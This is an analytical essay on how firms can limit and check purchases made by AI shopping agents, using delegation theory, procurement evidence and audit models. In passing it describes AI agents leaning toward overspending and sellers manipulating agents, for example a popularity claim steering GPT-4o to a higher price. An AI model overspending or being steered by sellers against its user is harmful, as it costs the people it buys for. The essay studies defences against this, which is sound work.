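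The break-even rule covers the few purchases in which someone has deceived the agent, while delegation theory is about a delegate that overspends a little on almost everything. The delegate's lean, which economists call "bias", is how much it would overspend if nobody stopped it.

An AI agent can be biased toward spending for several reasons. If its developer trained it to complete tasks, it may prefer buying something to reporting that nothing suitable is for sale. Its provider may earn a commission on each sale. Sellers can also steer the agent toward spending more, as when a claim of popularity led GPT-4o to accept a higher price.

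### The best cap for an agent that overspends

In the standard version of the problem, the right size of an order, s, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 might stand for $1,000. The agent knows s but wants to spend s + b, where b is its lean. The firm doesn't know s and can't pay the agent to behave better, so it can only decide which amounts to allow. The harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size, so ordering $200 too much or too little is four times as bad as missing by $100.

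A cap k is a spending limit with no option to ask for more. Under it, the agent spends s + b or k, whichever is less. A small increase in the cap affects only the orders that hit it. The increase helps if the right sizes of those orders average more than k, and hurts if they average less. The best cap therefore equals the average right size of the orders that hit it.

An order hits the cap when s is above k − b. The right sizes of those orders run from k − b to 1, so their average is (1 + k − b)/2. Setting this equal to k gives

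k = 1 − b.

An agent with a $100 lean should have a $900 cap. It hits the cap whenever the right order is above $800, and those right orders average $900. With a $300 lean, the cap falls to $700. With a $500 lean, the cap is $500 and every order hits it, so the agent's knowledge no longer affects what the firm buys. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) analysed this case, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) builds on the same model. If the firm can't use payments, no other rule does better than this cap.

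The next table shows what mistakes cost the firm if a $100 miss costs $10 and a $200 miss therefore costs $40.

| Lean | Best cap | Orders below the cap | Average cost without a cap | Average cost with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $900 | 80% | $10.00 | $8.67 |
| $200 | $800 | 60% | $40.00 | $29.33 |
| $300 | $700 | 40% | $90.00 | $54.00 |
| $500 | $500 | None | $250.00 | $83.33 |

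Ordering $500 every month, regardless of need, also costs $83.33 on average. Even an agent with no cap costs less than that until its lean reaches about $289.

The cap saves little when the lean is small. For an agent with a $100 lean, the $900 cap saves $1.33 per order, but halving the lean to $50 would cut the average cost from $8.67 to $2.33. A firm should therefore try to reduce the lean, perhaps by switching models or removing promotional text from the pages the agent reads, before it puts much time into choosing the exact cap.

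To measure how far an agent tends to order too much or too little, someone can work out the right size for 50 past orders and compare it with what the agent bought. The sample should leave out orders that hit the cap, because they don't show how much more the agent would have spent without it.

If the firm is unsure of the agent's lean, it should set the cap somewhat lower than the average lean suggests. For example, if the lean is equally likely to be $100 or $300, the average of $200 suggests an $800 cap, but the best single cap is about $776 because large leans do disproportionate harm. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that giving every delegate the same cap is optimal when large mistakes are sufficiently more harmful to the principal than small ones. Otherwise, it can be better to let delegates choose between different terms, so that their choices reveal their leans. If the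 delegate is software, the firm can usually learn more by testing it.

### When a plain cap is the wrong rule

A cap lets an agent spend any amount up to a limit. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which a single unbroken range like this is the best rule, and shows that they hold when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) finds that a cap is best for any smooth distribution of needs when the delegate's bias is small. A firm whose agent overspends slightly can therefore use a cap without knowing exactly how its needs vary.

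Melumad and Shibano found that a permitted spending range can stop being optimal when an agent's bias toward overspending or underspending changes a lot with the amount needed. For example, an agent might order too much when little is needed and too little when a lot is. If the right order is anywhere from $0 to $1,000 and the agent wants to spend $400 plus a fifth of the right amount, its orders range only from $400 to $600. Letting it choose freely costs an average of $53.33 per order.

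Forbidding amounts in the middle works better. If the firm allows only $250 or $750, the agent chooses $250 when the right order is below $500 and $750 when it is above, because in each case that option is closer to what it wants. The average cost falls to $20.83. The agent knows roughly how much the office needs, and the wide gap between the options makes it use that knowledge.

A list of permitted amounts also works well when needs come in only a few sizes. Anesi and Seidmann show that the best rule in this case is structured differently from a plain cap, although it approaches the cap as the number of possible sizes grows. Suppose an office always needs $100, $500 or $900 of supplies, each equally often, and the agent wants to spend $150 more than is needed. A $900 cap lets it overspend on the two smaller orders, at an average cost of $15. If it can order only those three amounts, it picks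 the right one every time, because the next size up is further from the amount it wants. The list stops working once the extra amount the agent wants to spend exceeds half the gap between sizes, which is $200 here.

### Letting the agent ask for more

A firm can also let the agent request a review before spending more than the cap, which turns the cap into a review threshold. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a principal who can pay to verify what the delegate knows. They find that if verification is cheap enough, the best rule is a "threshold with an escape clause". The delegate either chooses freely below the threshold or, to go above it, requests verification and receives the right amount.

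The agent in the next example always tries to spend 20% more than the right amount. A review costs $5, including the average value of deals lost to waiting. It reveals the right amount, which the firm then spends. The cap is $424.

Suppose an agent can spend up to $424 without a review, and a review approves only what the office needs. When the office needs $400, the agent would spend $480 if it could. A review would limit it to $400, so it spends $424 without asking. When the office needs $600, the agent would spend $720 if it could. It asks for a review because that lets it spend $600 instead of $424. Because a review also removes its overspending, the agent requests one only when the need is above the cap.

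The cap is $424 because the worst overspend it allows costs the firm $5, the same as a review. That overspend happens when the office needs about $354 and the agent spends $424, an extra $71. With a higher cap, some unreviewed overspends would cost more than checking them, while a lower cap would make the firm pay for reviews that save less than $5.

| Rule | Average cost per order |
|---|---|
| No cap | $13.33 |
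| Cap of $857, no reviews | $6.80 |
| Cap of $424, with reviews on request | $3.59 |

About 58% of orders go to review under the last rule, so it suits a firm with time to spare. If a busy queue raises the cost of a review to $10, the best cap with reviews rises to $600 and the average cost to $6.00. Once a review costs about $12, the $857 cap without reviews does just as well.

These savings depend on the reviewer correcting the amount. If the office needs $600 worth of goods and the reviewer approves the agent's request for $720, the firm pays for the review and still overspends by $120. The approval screen should let the reviewer change the quantity, and should show the stock and planned use from a source other than the agent.

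Halac and Yared also find that when verification costs more, the best rule may be to review only mid-sized requests and let some large ones through. For example, a firm might allow its agent to spend up to $400 or exactly $900 without asking, and review anything in between. If the office needs $500, the agent wants $600. It accepts a review, which will grant $500, because that is closer to $600 than $900 is. If the office needs $800, the agent wants $960 and spends $900 unchecked, which wastes $100 but saves the cost of a review.

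The gap between $400 and $900 prevents some overspending without a review, since an agent that would spend only slightly too much won't jump from $400 to $900. But an agent that would choose an amount near the top of the gap will. If the office needs $700 and the agent would choose $840, it spends $900 and wastes $200. The firm has to accept that waste in return for fewer reviews.

Few systems are likely to adopt this rule for general purchases. It relies on the agent having only a slight tendency to overspend, and a fake shop that has deceived the agent can charge exactly $900. The rule would also be hard to maintain, because a manager who sees a $900 order go through unchecked while a $500 order waits will probably want to change it. Halac and Yared show that if the principal can't commit to outcomes that are inefficient given what it has learned, the ordinary escape clause is always best.

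The rule makes more sense when the large amount is for one known item. A company could let its agent renew a $900 software licence with a named supplier and still review other purchases above $400. An AP2 mandate can already specify the item, the payee and the amount, so this needs no new technology.

### When the manager decides in name only

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever effectively makes the decision. A manager who must approve every purchase has formal authority, but if the manager is too busy to check them and accepts whatever the buyer recommends, the buyer has real authority.

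This part of the theory applies directly to AI agents. Users of Anthropic's coding tool, who approve nearly all individual permission prompts, probably have only formal authority over many of the commands. Lowering an agent's spending limit from $500 to $100 gives the manager more formal authority, but if the small orders fill the review queue, the manager may have less real control over the $2,000 orders. Letting the small orders through without review could give the manager more control.

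Aghion and Tirole also argue that overruling reduces a subordinate's initiative, because people put less effort into finding good options when someone else is likely to make the choice. A simplified example shows how much this can matter. A manager looks into a share E of purchases personally and always finds a good offer for those. A human buyer who expects this finds a good offer with probability 1 − E for the rest, because the buyer's effort pays off only if the manager stays out. The chance that at least one of them finds a good offer is

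E + (1 − E)².

| Share the manager looks into | Human buyer who loses interest | Software that finds a good offer 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| Half | 75% | 95% |
| 80% | 84% | 98% |

Moderate interference by the manager gives the worst result when the buyer is human, because the manager covers only half the purchases and the buyer has partly given up on the others. Software that always searches equally hard doesn't have this problem, so more involvement by the manager only helps, apart from the time it takes.

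An AI agent may learn from refusals. If it keeps notes between tasks, several refusals of unfamiliar sellers may lead it to stop searching them, even after the manager's reasons no longer apply. A firm can check for this by giving the same shopping tasks to a copy of the agent without the notes and comparing how many sellers each version considers. A provider that trains its model on users' approvals could also teach it to propose whatever people tend to approve.

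The original argument applies fully to the employees who use the agent, because they are people. An employee whose requests are often refused may stop looking for better products or buy them outside the system.

### What happened when human buyers got more freedom

The best experimental evidence comes from government offices in Punjab, Pakistan. In *The allocation of authority in organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the provincial government on about 600 procurement officers, who buy routine goods such as stationery. Normally, a monitor had to approve a purchase before the government paid for it. The experiment shifted authority from monitors to some of the officers by giving them cash to spend without that approval and limiting the paperwork that monitors could demand.

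Autonomy lowered the prices these officers paid by about 9%, without lowering quality. The savings were greater where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. One likely reason is that sellers charge more when they expect to wait for payment.

Sellers might treat slow AI agents the same way, which would add a cost that the lapse probability doesn't capture. If a firm's agent often takes two days to confirm an order, suppliers may start quoting it higher prices, and the firm would pay more even on deals that never lapse. A firm can check for this by comparing its agent's quotes with those for a similar buyer that pays at once.

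A 9% saving on a $200 purchase is $18. At that rate, buying without approval would roughly break even if it caused the buyer to lose the full price of one additional purchase in ten. But the 9% figure comes from officials whose approvals could take months, so a firm whose reviewers answer in two minutes should expect to save far less.

Officers in the experiment who had more autonomy also spent more time on purchasing, but prices fell only where monitors caused delays. This suggests that the savings depended on removing the delays as well as on the officers' extra effort. The result is therefore more relevant to software, which may not try harder when it has more freedom but does lose from waiting.

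VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, warns that autonomy might eventually attract dishonest people to the job, and suggests combining it with rigorous checks after purchase. That risk doesn't apply to AI agents, but giving them more autonomy could attract dishonest sellers, and an experiment with honest suppliers of stationery would not show how many.

### A spending threshold in US government purchasing

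American federal agencies provide evidence on much larger purchases. Below a set amount, a contracting officer can buy using informal quotations. Above it, the officer has to write a formal evaluation plan, have a team score the proposals, and usually negotiate with the leading bidders. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) studied what happened when this threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in the 2011 financial year.

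Agencies awarded about 4,100 more contracts a year than they would have under the old threshold, and spent over $500 million more. Some contracts that officers had kept just below $100,000 grew larger, but about two-thirds of the increase above that amount came from contracts that agencies would not otherwise have awarded. The strict rules had deterred purchases before they came up for approval.

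If employees know that an AI agent's purchases above $200 take a day to approve, they may not ask it for a $250 item that would save them hours. The wrongful refusal rate doesn't count purchases that nobody requested, so a firm should ask employees what they have stopped buying, or raise the limit for one team and see what that team buys.

Contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 also went better once officers had more freedom. Cost overruns fell by about $2,800 per contract, or 32%, and delays by about six days, or 7%. Carril's combined measure of quality improved by 0.03 standard deviations, so the overall change was small. These figures describe how smoothly contracts ran, not whether the government bought the right thing. In a sample of 390 technology projects, however, officials tended to give higher ratings to projects whose contracts ran more smoothly.

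Carril then used a model to estimate that the best threshold is $345,000, more than double the one agencies were using. In the model, some officers act in the government's interest and others overpay, through corruption or inefficiency. Strict rules stop the overpayment but burden everyone. Officers who act in the government's interest handle an estimated 82% of contracts, and following the strict rules costs an average of $12,800 per contract.

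That $12,800 is 12.8% of a $100,000 contract but only 3.7% of a $345,000 one. A threshold based on the amount works well for these contracts because the possible waste grows with the price, while the cost of paperwork doesn't grow much. But the loss when review makes an AI agent miss a deal also grows with the price, so an amount limit is easier to defend for offers that won't expire during review.

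The threshold has since risen to $350,000 in an inflation adjustment in October 2025. It matches Carril's figure partly by accident, because the model used data from before 2011 and prices have risen by nearly half since then. In today's money, the estimate would be roughly $500,000. If a company sets a $200 limit for its agents and never updates it, inflation will make the limit a little stricter every year.

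*Public Procurement in the European Union* (Molander, 2014) used purchases by Swedish central and local government to estimate that the best threshold is only €5,000 to €6,000. This is the amount at which procurement rules should begin to apply at all, whereas Carril's threshold separates light rules from strict ones. The closer American comparison is the limit for micro-purchases, which officials can usually make with a government payment card. That limit rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

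Companies could use several levels of review for their agents too. Small orders would go through immediately, software would compare prices for larger ones, and only the largest would need a person's approval. The price comparison would cost little to add and could catch many of the overpayments that reviewers miss.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Carril cites research in which discretion improved results in Italy and worsened them in Hungary, and suggests that the difference depends on how many officials share the government's goals. An office with 50 human buyers has a mixture of good and bad ones, but 50 copies of an AI agent are likely to have much the same tendencies, so a firm could find that nearly all of them deserve a higher limit or that none do. The firm can find out more cheaply than a government can, by giving one copy a set of test purchases.

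### Why a cap does little against fake shops

Delegation theory assumes that the agent knows more than the firm and uses that knowledge to overspend. An agent that has fallen for a fake shop is mistaken, so giving it more freedom doesn't put better information to use. The theory also concerns how much the agent spends, whereas manipulation often changes what it buys. The overpriced T-shirt, for example, was well within the user's spending limit.

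Adding the risk of a fake shop to the model barely changes the best cap. In the example with the $100 lean, suppose that each order also has a probability p of losing everything the agent spends. On the $1,000 scale, and with the same cost of mistakes as before, the best cap becomes

k = 1 − b − p/(1 − p).

A 3% risk of losing the order to a fake shop lowers the limit from $900 to about $869. The reduction is small because a lower limit saves only the last few dollars of a lost order, while making the firm buy too little on every sound order that reaches the limit. Lowering it enough to protect the firm meaningfully would make the agent useless for large orders. A firm worried about fake shops should keep the limit that suits its agent's lean and send orders from unfamiliar sellers to review when the risk exceeds the break-even level.

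## Which purchases to check when sellers adapt

A dishonest seller who learns that a firm's agent pays for anything under $200 without asking can charge $199. Purchases just below the limit are then riskier than the firm measured before setting it, so the firm needs checks that still work after sellers adapt to them.

### Why manipulation gathers below a limit

Suppose a firm reviews every purchase above $200 and pays for the rest without review. A fake shop that charges $199 always keeps the money. If it charges more than $200, the weaker reviewer catches it 45% of the time, so it keeps 55% of its price on average. That average exceeds $199 only if the price is above $362. Fake shops that would have charged between $200 and $362 therefore charge $199 instead. With the better reviewer, the range extends to $822, so improving the reviewers pushes more manipulation under the limit.

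Sellers can find the review threshold without inside information. If an agent confirms $190 orders in seconds but takes ten minutes to confirm $210 orders, a seller can find it with a few test offers.

Government purchasing shows how strongly people react to such limits. In July 2006, a Czech reform let public bodies choose which suppliers to invite, as long as they invited at least five and their own estimate of the contract's cost was below a set amount. Above that amount, they usually had to let any company bid. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts clustered just below the new limits. The next table uses figures from a 2015 draft of the study, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, which covers over 45,000 contracts worth about $52 billion. Some figures may have changed before publication.

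| Type of contract | Extra contracts just below the limit | Extra contracts as a share of the number expected per CZK 250,000 of value | Actual number in the band compared with the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 581 | 935% | 4.1 times |
| Services | 501 | 303% | 2.0 times |
| Goods | 282 | 200% | 1.7 times |

The band is CZK 750,000 wide, or about $37,500. The percentages look more dramatic than the last column because they compare the extra contracts in the whole band with the number expected in a third of it. In total, 1,364 contracts seem to have moved below the limits, about 11% of those awarded under the simplified procedure. The pile-up of construction contracts first became clear in 2007 and stayed at the limit until the data end in 2010, instead of rising with construction prices.

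Firms with untraceable owners became about three times as likely to win contracts just below the limit. A purchasing firm that adopts a $200 limit should therefore expect $195 purchases to be riskier than $150 ones.

In the Czech case, the buyers adjusted the values. Employees who find review annoying could do the same with an AI agent, so the firm has to watch its own staff as well as sellers. Employees can also split an order. In *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) found that Colombian officials avoided thresholds both by reducing a contract's value and by splitting it into several contracts. Someone with enough authority can also raise the limit itself. IACRC's *Red Flag*, an anti-corruption guide, gives the example of officials who raise the limit for contracts without competition from $50,000 to $100,000.

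A cluster of prices below a limit doesn't prove that anyone lost money. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found that Italian administrations led by appointed officials kept public works contracts below thresholds, which reduced the number of bidders but improved some other outcomes. Many honest shops also charge $199 out of habit, so a firm should compare prices before and after it introduced the limit, as the Czech study did.

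### Why random checks can beat a fixed rule

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) models offenders as weighing the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. A firm can therefore deter seller misconduct with many checks and a small penalty or with few checks and a large one. Checks take reviewers' time and large penalties may not, which favours few checks but doesn't settle which purchases to check.

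*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) examines which cases to audit when someone can't see another person's income or losses without paying for an audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract requires an audit of every case within one fixed range. An insurance policy with a deductible works this way. The customer claims only for losses above the deductible, and the insurer inspects every claim.

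An insurance deductible differs from a review threshold because policyholders gain nothing by keeping a claim under the deductible, where the insurer pays nothing. A dishonest seller can collect up to $199 from a purchasing agent by staying under the review limit. Checking only a fixed range of purchases is therefore safe only if sellers can't profit from lying about purchases outside that range.

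Townsend also shows that random audits can do better even in the insurance setting. Suppose a business earns $100 in a good year and $40 in a bad one, and owes its investor $60 or $20 respectively. Only the owner sees the earnings. Under the fixed rule, the investor audits every report of a bad year, and an owner who lied loses the full $100. In a good year, an honest owner keeps $40, while a liar keeps $80 without an audit and nothing with one. If the investor audits a random half of the bad-year reports, a liar keeps $40 on average, the same as an honest owner, so the other half of the audits are unnecessary.

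Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out efficient random audit schemes for cases where both sides care only about average amounts. In these schemes, the chance of an audit falls as wealth rises, because people are tempted to claim to be poor, and people get a rebate after an audit. According to Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits can also be best when the person facing the audit dislikes risk.

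Sellers are usually tempted to lie in order to charge more, so the chance of a check should rise with the price. Faster payment for sellers who pass might serve the same purpose as the rebate.

### How many checks deter a seller

Let x be the share of purchases that the firm checks, g the seller's gain from a manipulation that succeeds, and F the seller's loss when a reviewer catches it. A reviewer catches a manipulated purchase with probability xq. Manipulation then earns the seller, on average,

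(1 − xq)g − xqF.

This is zero or less when

x ≥ g / (q(g + F)).

Suppose a seller gains $90 by sending a worthless copy of the $200 trainers, and loses $300 in penalties and future business if a reviewer catches it. To deter the seller, the firm has to check 51% of purchases with the weaker reviewer (q = 45%) and 30% with the better one (q = 75.8%). With the inattentive reviewer (q = 13.6%), the formula gives 170%, so even checking every purchase would not deter the seller.

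Deterrence can justify checks that the break-even rule would reject. With the better reviewer and a 5% lapse probability, checking a sound purchase costs $4.20 on average, so checking 30% of them costs about $1.28 per purchase. If these checks turn every manipulated purchase into a sound one, the firm avoids a $200 loss and gains $20 each time, for a total benefit of $220. The checks pay for themselves if more than about 0.6% of purchases would otherwise be manipulated. Without deterrence, the break-even risk is 2.7%.

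This calculation assumes the firm's checks matter to the seller. If a firm checks half of its purchases but makes up only a tenth of a seller's business, and other buyers check nothing, then on average only 5% of the seller's sales are checked. The seller has no reason to change unless it can recognise this firm's agents. Deterrence therefore works better for wallet providers, marketplaces and large customers than for a small office.

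Sellers also differ in how much they stand to lose. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study a decision maker who can check the claims people make to qualify for something. Checking everyone at the same rate deters those who would lose most, but those with the least to lose keep cheating. If one seller of the trainers would lose $1,000 and another $300, the better reviewer deters the first by checking 11% of purchases but has to check 30% to deter both. Deterring every seller can therefore cost more than tolerating some manipulation.

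Raising the penalty reduces the number of checks needed but doesn't protect honest sellers. With F at $3,000, the better reviewer needs to check only 4% of purchases. But that reviewer refuses 14.2% of the sound purchases checked, and if each wrongful refusal triggers the penalty, an honest seller loses about $16 per sale on average, compared with $13 when F is $300. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with little checking, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties with more checking. A second person should confirm the manipulation before anyone punishes the seller.

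### Rates that leave no safe price

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, calculate how often to check claims of different sizes, such as benefit applications, when people adapt to the checking rates. Cheats all make whichever false claim is most profitable after allowing for the risk of an audit, even if it is only slightly more profitable than the rest. The rates therefore have to make false claims equally profitable.

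Suppose a seller gains 45% of the price from a manipulation, as with the trainers, and F stays at $300. The next table shows the share of purchases the firm has to check at each price.

| Price | Weaker reviewer | Better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 6% | 4% |
| $50 | 16% | 9% |
| $200 | 51% | 30% |
| $500 | 95% | 57% |
| $1,000 | Checks don't deter | 79% |
| $2,000 | Checks don't deter | 99% |

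Under this schedule, a dishonest seller risks being caught at every price, so manipulation can't concentrate in a price range that goes unchecked. Above about $2,090, even having the better reviewer check every purchase won't deter the seller. The firm should still review those purchases if they pass the break-even rule, but it needs a larger penalty or another safeguard to make manipulation unprofitable.

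Sellers can also switch methods. If reviewers compare prices but never check descriptions, a seller can charge the normal price for worse shoes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when people can cheat in several ways, checks deter them only if they make every profitable way too risky. A random check should therefore cover the seller, the item and the price.

### Sellers with nothing to lose

An anonymous shop that can reopen under another name has an F close to zero. The deterrence condition then requires xq to be 1, which means checking every purchase with a perfect reviewer. Even if the better reviewer checks every purchase, 24.2% of the shop's attempts succeed, so it averages about $22 per attempt. Checks still reduce the firm's losses, so the firm should ignore deterrence and use the break-even rule to decide whether to review purchases from such shops.

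A deposit can give an anonymous seller something to lose. If the firm reviews every purchase from new sellers, deterring one who could gain $90 by cheating takes a deposit of at least $29 with the better reviewer, $110 with the weaker one and $572 with the inattentive one. A marketplace can demand deposits more easily than a single buyer can, but large deposits would also keep out small honest shops.

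If a marketplace delays payment for a single sale and a reviewer catches the seller cheating, the seller loses only money it didn't yet have. The delay is more effective when the marketplace holds the money from many sales at once. Suppose a shop cheats on 30 sales before its first payout, and the better reviewer checks a random 10% of them. The shop avoids being caught only about 9% of the time, and otherwise the marketplace can return all 30 payments. A criminal could respond by opening 30 shops with one sale each, so the marketplace also has to make new shops slow or costly to open.

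### Why the checker is tempted to stop

When checks deter every seller from manipulating purchases, there is nothing for them to find. Each check of the trainers still costs $4.20 but prevents no visible loss, so a manager looking at last quarter's results will want to stop checking. Once the checks stop, sellers notice and start cheating again, and the manager brings the checks back.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. When neither side can make a binding promise, no pair of fixed choices lasts, because one side always gains by changing. In equilibrium, both choose at random. Sellers cheat just often enough that a check breaks even for the firm, and the firm checks just often enough that cheating breaks even for sellers:

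p = (mB + c) / (LA + mB) and x = g / (q(g + F)).

The first formula is the same as the break-even rule. For the trainers and the better reviewer, sellers manipulate 2.7% of purchases and the firm checks 30%.

The equilibrium risk of manipulation depends only on the firm's own costs and losses, while the share of purchases checked depends on the seller's gain and penalty. Raising the penalty F from $300 to $1,000 therefore cuts the share checked from 30% to 11% but leaves the risk at 2.7%. Cheaper and faster reviews would lower the risk, to 1.8% if they were free and instant.

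*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a game between an AI program that answers questions and another that audits it, where stronger penalties weaken the incentive to audit. The paper also notes that the two programs generally don't settle into the equilibrium by gradual learning. A firm might similarly see waves of manipulation followed by bursts of checking.

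A firm gains more if it can commit to its checks. In the example, it gains about $14.10 per purchase in equilibrium and $18.70 if sellers know it will keep checking 30%. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call it "leadership" when the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In this simple game, the firm checks equally often with or without commitment. But Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, uses a richer model of contracts and finds that audits are more frequent when the principal can't commit to them.

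The case for random checks is also weaker when a firm can't commit to its review policy. Ahmadzadeh finds that a regulator should inspect some firms at random if it can commit to both its standards and its inspections, but that a fixed inspection rule is at least as good if it can commit to only one. A firm whose managers will quietly cancel random checks may be better off reviewing every purchase from new sellers.

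Software can strengthen the commitment to random checks by choosing the purchases and holding each payment until a reviewer decides. The firm could also delegate the checks. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can get the full benefit of committing to tax audits by delegating audit policy to a manager with a simple incentive scheme. The firm could likewise pay a separate team for completing the random checks and catching planted test purchases, because a bonus for catching real problems instead would shrink as the checks deterred them.

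### Checking before or after payment

A check before payment can lose a good deal, while a check afterwards can come too late to recover the money. Suppose the firm gets back a share ρ of the money from manipulated purchases that it catches after payment. If fake offers never lapse and returns cost nothing, checking afterwards is better than checking beforehand when

ρ ≥ 1 − (1 − p)mw(1 − f) / (pqL).

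If the trainers carry a 5% risk and the firm uses the better reviewer, it needs to recover 89% of the money when 5% of deals lapse during review, but only 57% when 20% do.

A later check may also catch more, because the reviewer can look at the shoes instead of the seller's description. If that raises the catch rate from 75.8% to 95%, the required share falls from 89% to 71%.

| Purchase | Can the buyer get the money back? | When the harm shows | Better time to check |
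|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers from a large shop | Usually | On delivery | After delivery |
| Concert tickets from a reseller | Rarely | At the concert | Before payment |
| Bank transfer to a new supplier | Rarely | When nothing arrives | Before payment |
| Paper from a regular supplier | Usually, as credit | On delivery | After delivery, in batches |
| Monthly software subscription | Only future months | After some use | Before the first renewal |

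A check made after the purchase has to happen once the harm shows but before the right to a refund ends. If a consumer has 14 days to return a pair of shoes, a check three days after delivery works, but a monthly check may come too late. A laptop battery could fail after three months, when such a return period has ended, so the reviewer needs to look at the seller's warranty before the agent pays.

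Frequent checks also limit repeated losses. If an agent orders every day from a supplier that has started to overcharge, a weekly check that always detects overcharging limits the loss to at most seven orders, and a monthly one limits it to about 30.

Checking a purchase after payment deters only sellers who will still be in business when the check happens. A fake shop that has already withdrawn the money has nothing more to lose, so the check has to happen either before the buyer pays or before the shop receives the money.

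### A rule that leaves little room to adapt

A firm can review every large purchase and check smaller ones at random. The next table shows this policy for the better reviewer, with the same gains and penalties as before. The volumes are invented.

| Price | Share to check | Purchases per month | Checks per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 10% | 600 | 60 |
| $50 to $200 | 31% | 300 | 93 |
| $200 to $500 | 57% | 70 | 40 |
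| $500 to $1,000 | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| Above $1,000 | 100% | 10 | 10 |

Each rate is high enough to deter manipulation at the top price in its band, so a seller gains nothing by charging just under $50 or $200. The rule takes 219 checks a month, while reviewing every purchase above $200 takes 100. The extra checks are worthwhile only if they deter enough manipulation.

If the firm has too few reviewers for these rates, it can lower what its agents may spend with unfamiliar sellers. Capping those purchases at $50 reduces what a seller can gain, so a 10% review rate is enough. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) likewise find that someone who can carry out only a few audits should combine targeted random audits with changes to the amounts they hand out.

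Random checks offer some protection against splitting. If a seller divides a $2,400 order into 48 orders of $50, a fixed $200 limit would miss all of them. With a 10% checking rate and independent checks, the better reviewer would catch at least one about 98% of the time. The firm then has to review its other purchases from that seller, or it will recover only $50.

A cumulative limit makes it harder to avoid review with small orders, because the firm reviews any order that takes the total above $1,000. The firm should keep separate totals for each seller, employee and type of item, because a dishonest seller can use several names and an employee can use several sellers. Each total should cover the last 30 days, not the calendar month. Otherwise an agent could spend $999 on the 31st and another $999 on the 1st without review.

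The software should wait until the seller has signed the final offer before choosing whether to check a purchase, and it should remember the choice. If a dishonest seller can withdraw an order that goes to review and submit it again, a 31% checking rate stops almost nothing, because the order has a 69% chance of avoiding review each time. A resubmitted order from the same seller for the same item should go straight back to the reviewer.

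## Who bears the loss, and how competition moves the threshold

In the calculations so far, whoever set the review threshold also lost the money when a manipulated purchase got through. For consumer purchases, the platform (the company that supplies the shopping agent or the wallet) usually chooses the default threshold, but the loss often falls on the user, a bank or a seller. A platform that bears little of the loss has little reason to delay purchases for review, and even less if faster rivals are taking its customers.

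### A threshold set by someone who pays a fifth of the loss

Let s be the share of the loss L that falls on whoever sets the threshold. If that party still gets the whole gain from a sound purchase and pays for the review, the break-even rule becomes

p ≥ (mB + c) / (sLA + mB).

The next table applies it to the $200 trainers.

| Share of the loss (s) | Review starts at (weaker reviewer) | Review starts at (better reviewer) |
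|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 22.0% |

With the weaker reviewer, a buyer who bears the whole loss should refuse any purchase with a risk above 13.9%. A decision-maker who bears a fifth of the loss starts asking for review only at 14.2%, a risk at which the buyer would rather not buy. At a 10% risk, this decision-maker gains 91 cents per purchase by skipping review, while everyone else loses an average of $7.64.

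The threshold moves because the decision-maker's share of the loss differs from its share of the gain and the review cost. A decision-maker with a fifth of each would choose 3.1%, the same threshold as the buyer.

A platform usually gets only a small part of the gain. Suppose it earns a $4 commission on every completed purchase, manipulated or not, and users review purchases in their own time. With the weaker reviewer, the platform never wants review if it bears 2% of the loss or less, because its commission then at least covers its share of the loss. If it bears 5%, it wants review once the risk of manipulation reaches 15.2%. Its threshold matches the buyer's when it bears about 19% of the loss, so it doesn't need to bear the full loss to choose well. If it did, it would want review from a risk of 0.5%, which would hold up many purchases that are better left alone and could leave users with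 too many approval requests.

### Who pays now when an agent is deceived

US law distinguishes payments a customer authorised from those they did not. If a thief uses a stolen credit card, the holder owes at most $50. The limit for a debit card is also $50 if the holder reports the theft within two business days of learning of it. After that, the limit rises to $500, and a holder who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can lose the protection for later payments.

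These limits may not help someone whose agent was deceived. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for US banks, notes that customers who give their card details to another person may be liable for payments they didn't intend that person to make. It concludes that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make". The association has an interest in this reading because its members would otherwise have to pay, and it isn't clear that software counts as another person. The type of fraud could also matter, because US rules treat a payment as unauthorised if a criminal makes it with card details obtained from the customer by fraud. A user whose agent typed a card number into a fake site would have a better case if a criminal then used the number elsewhere than if the agent had paid the fake shop directly.

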